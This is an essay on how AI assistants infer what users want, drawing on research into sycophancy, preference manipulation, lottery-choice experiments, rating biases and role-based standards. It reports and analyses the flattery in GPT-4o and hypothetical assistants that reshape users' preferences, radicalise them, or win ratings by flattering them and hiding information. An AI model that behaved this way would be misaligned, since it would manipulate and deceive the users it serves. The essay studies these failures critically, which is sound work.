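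OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of users and looked at their ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how much they used the product. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because users had rated it well, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The article attributes the sycophancy to overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. That is a stronger claim than OpenAI's, and the company's account does not separate the effect of this data from that of the other changes.

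The ratings may well have accurately recorded how people felt about individual answers. A user who is told that her plan to leave her job is brilliant may sincerely press thumbs-up, then find out months later that it wasn't. A thumbs-up also depends on what she expected. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how its performance compared with their expectations. Someone who expects criticism and gets praise may be especially likely to approve.

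A defender of behavioural evidence could say that users soon complained about the flattery, so the problem was that OpenAI had measured their reactions too early. OpenAI partly agreed, saying in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help when people come to dislike the flattery, but less when they come to depend on it.

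### When the assistant changes what the user wants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developer has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than constantly encouraging them to eat well. It therefore soothes Alice until she stops worrying, orders fast food and is truly satisfied. Her long-term ratings would be excellent, although the Alice who made the original request might be horrified.

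Carroll and colleagues use another example to calculate when a system scores higher by influencing a user. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows them to him, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. The first one scores −100 by his preferences at the time, and each one after that scores 100. If showing him nothing scores zero, the system loses 100 by influencing him over one step, breaks even over two and gains 100 over three. They prove that, in a broad class of cases with two possible sets of preferences, a long enough horizon always makes influence worthwhile if it leads to a higher average score, because the initial loss happens only once and the gain repeats.

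A shorter horizon isn't a reliable remedy. A system that optimises only for the next step can do well by showing clickbait, because its objective doesn't count the later loss of users' trust. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

They compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count when a person's preferences can change, and find a problem with each:

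| Preferences that score the system's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those she has at the moment of each action | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those she had at the start | The system may keep her from changing her mind, or make her later self miserable |
| Those she would have had without the system | The system cannot help her develop beyond that point, and may still influence her badly |
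| Her current ones, provided that the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her current ones, looking one step ahead | The system may still exploit her, as with clickbait |
| One set that the designer regards as correct | The designer has to choose the set, and pursuing it may still change her |
| All those she could come to have, none of which may fare worse than without the system | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

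Recommenders that maximise engagement over time resemble the top row, because each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. RLHF resembles the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it. An assistant may therefore learn to win people over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The last rule requires unanimity, like Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation.

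Scoring an assistant by its user's initial preferences can harm the user, even though it gives the assistant no reward for satisfying new ones. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate it if he became one. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he was.

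Few people would trust preferences like Bob's, which a system created by showing him conspiracy theories. But the same numbers could describe someone who hates exercise and doesn't want her assistant to mention it, yet would love it after a few sessions. The system's influence would then seem good for her. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure may not be enough to determine the right answer. Their examples are small and invented, so they show which behaviour an objective rewards but not how often deployed assistants change what people want.

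### Predicting choices and serving the chooser

Behaviour can be better evidence than instructions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 American adults each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions telling an AI model how to choose for them. They later made 13 similar choices. An AI given a person's earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of the later ones, compared with 71% for an AI given the instructions. Real money was at stake, so people had a reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions.

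The difference is statistically clear but small, at about 0.4 of a choice out of 13. An AI that knew nothing about the person already got 65% right. Two earlier choices from the harder questions were enough to match the written instructions' average performance.

The instructions seem to have done worse because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. When an AI model wrote the instructions from each person's earlier choices, the match rate rose to 73%. People were also poor at judging which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% handed their decisions to the AI that better predicted their choices, which was not significantly more than half.

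The experiment's conditions were favourable for revealed preference. Each person saw both options with their odds and average payments, and chose actively, without anything like autoplay or flattery. A log of late-night viewing has none of these advantages, so the result gives little support for inferring what is good for users from watch time.

An AI can also match a person's choices without serving her interests. Ellis and Huang measured success by what people later chose for themselves, so an AI that copied their mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them. They included questions designed to reveal a well-known inconsistency, in which someone prefers a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefers a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second choice has the same prizes with both chances divided by four, so under the standard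 theory of rational choice her preference should not change.

Whether an AI should reproduce this pattern depends on whether the pattern is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a similar problem, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Someone who would give up the pattern after a minute's explanation might prefer an AI that ignored it, while someone who values certainty might want an AI that respected it, even though both could have made the same 13 choices. Ellis and Huang note that when stated and revealed preferences differ, for example because people give too much weight to the present, it may be unclear which are the true ones.

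Users may also reward features of an assistant's answers that they never mention. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the public PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people said how much they valued seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and safety, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Of the features measured, length had the strongest link with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a scale from 1 to 100.

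People's stated priorities among qualities such as safety hardly predicted how they responded to text features meant to represent those qualities. For example, Chen and colleagues counted cautious phrases as a sign of safety, but these had almost no link with ratings, even though people had said that safety was important. Cautious phrases also had almost no link with whether people thought an answer was safe, so the result doesn't mean they were insincere. When Chen and colleagues instead measured each quality by other participants' opinions of the model, the stated priorities did predict ratings. People who cared relatively more about a quality gave relatively higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it.

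Specific requests were also informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. An assistant may therefore learn more from "please be brief" than from a settings page that asks whether the user values conciseness.

Yet personal information improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people prefer in general improved them by 1.11 points. In the lottery experiment, a person's own choices had raised accuracy from 65% to 74%. Answers differ in many more ways than lotteries, which vary only in their prizes and the chances of winning them, and the PRISM participants had a median of only six conversations. The data also date from late 2023, so people may respond differently to current models.

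A developer who trained a reward model on these ratings would probably teach an assistant to write long answers. People also found longer answers more factual, which could be because the answers contained more facts or only because they looked thorough. The developer would need another measure to find out whether length was good for users, such as whether users understood the subject better afterwards.

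Pooling people's choices can also hide a minority's preferences. If 88% of users prefer long answers and 12% prefer short ones, the formula for the odds gives long answers an advantage of 2, just as it would if every user preferred them 88% of the time. The assistant then learns to give long answers to everyone.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a method called welfare-aware preference acquisition. A developer has human answers for some comparisons and uses an AI model's guesses for the rest. The method determines whose answers to collect next, and can favour people whose preferences the AI guesses badly. Suppose the accuracy score is 0.6 for one person's preferences and 0.9 for another's, and a new answer would raise either score by the same small amount. With one of the settings tested, the first person's answer counts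 for about four times as much as the second's.

In one set of experiments, a system trained with human answers to 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the average gap between systems trained entirely on AI guesses and those trained entirely on the correct answers. The experiments used synthetic preferences, so the results may not carry over to real users.

In this method, "welfare" means how accurately the training data represent a person's preferences. A viewer who always chooses another video would have perfect welfare if the data recorded that correctly, even if she regretted staying up late every time. The method can make an assistant fairer to people with unusual preferences, but it doesn't test whether satisfying those preferences is good for them.

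### Judging an assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a target other than users' preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from more basic values and reasons, which can conflict. Two users may both prefer the longer answer, one because she wants the detail and the other because length makes her trust it. A reward model would learn the same thing from both, although only the second would want a longer answer that added nothing.

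They still think that matching preferences is reasonable for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality. For a general-purpose assistant, they would replace preferences with standards suited to its role, and have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards.

A student using an assistant to learn algebra might rate full solutions higher than hints. An assistant that matched her preferences would stop giving hints, but one that followed the standards for a good tutor would offer a hint first. Without relying on her clicks or ratings, a developer could check whether she later solved similar problems alone.

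Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that giving an assistant a separate objective for each task may not be enough. An assistant that maximises its total reward across tasks has an incentive to steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. The algebra tutor could score better by persuading the student to ask for jokes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that pursue a task once the user has set it but have no preference about which task she sets, though they admit it is unclear how to do this on a large scale.

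A role-based standard would give OpenAI a reason to reject flattery even while users were rewarding it, since telling people that bad plans are brilliant is poor assistance. But a company could choose a standard that suits its business. Stakeholders may also disagree, and what they agree to will depend on how the negotiators frame the question. A standard also wouldn't settle every case. A tutor who insists on hints doesn't help an adult student who needs one answer for a form due tonight, so the assistant has to work out from what she says and does which kind of help she needs.
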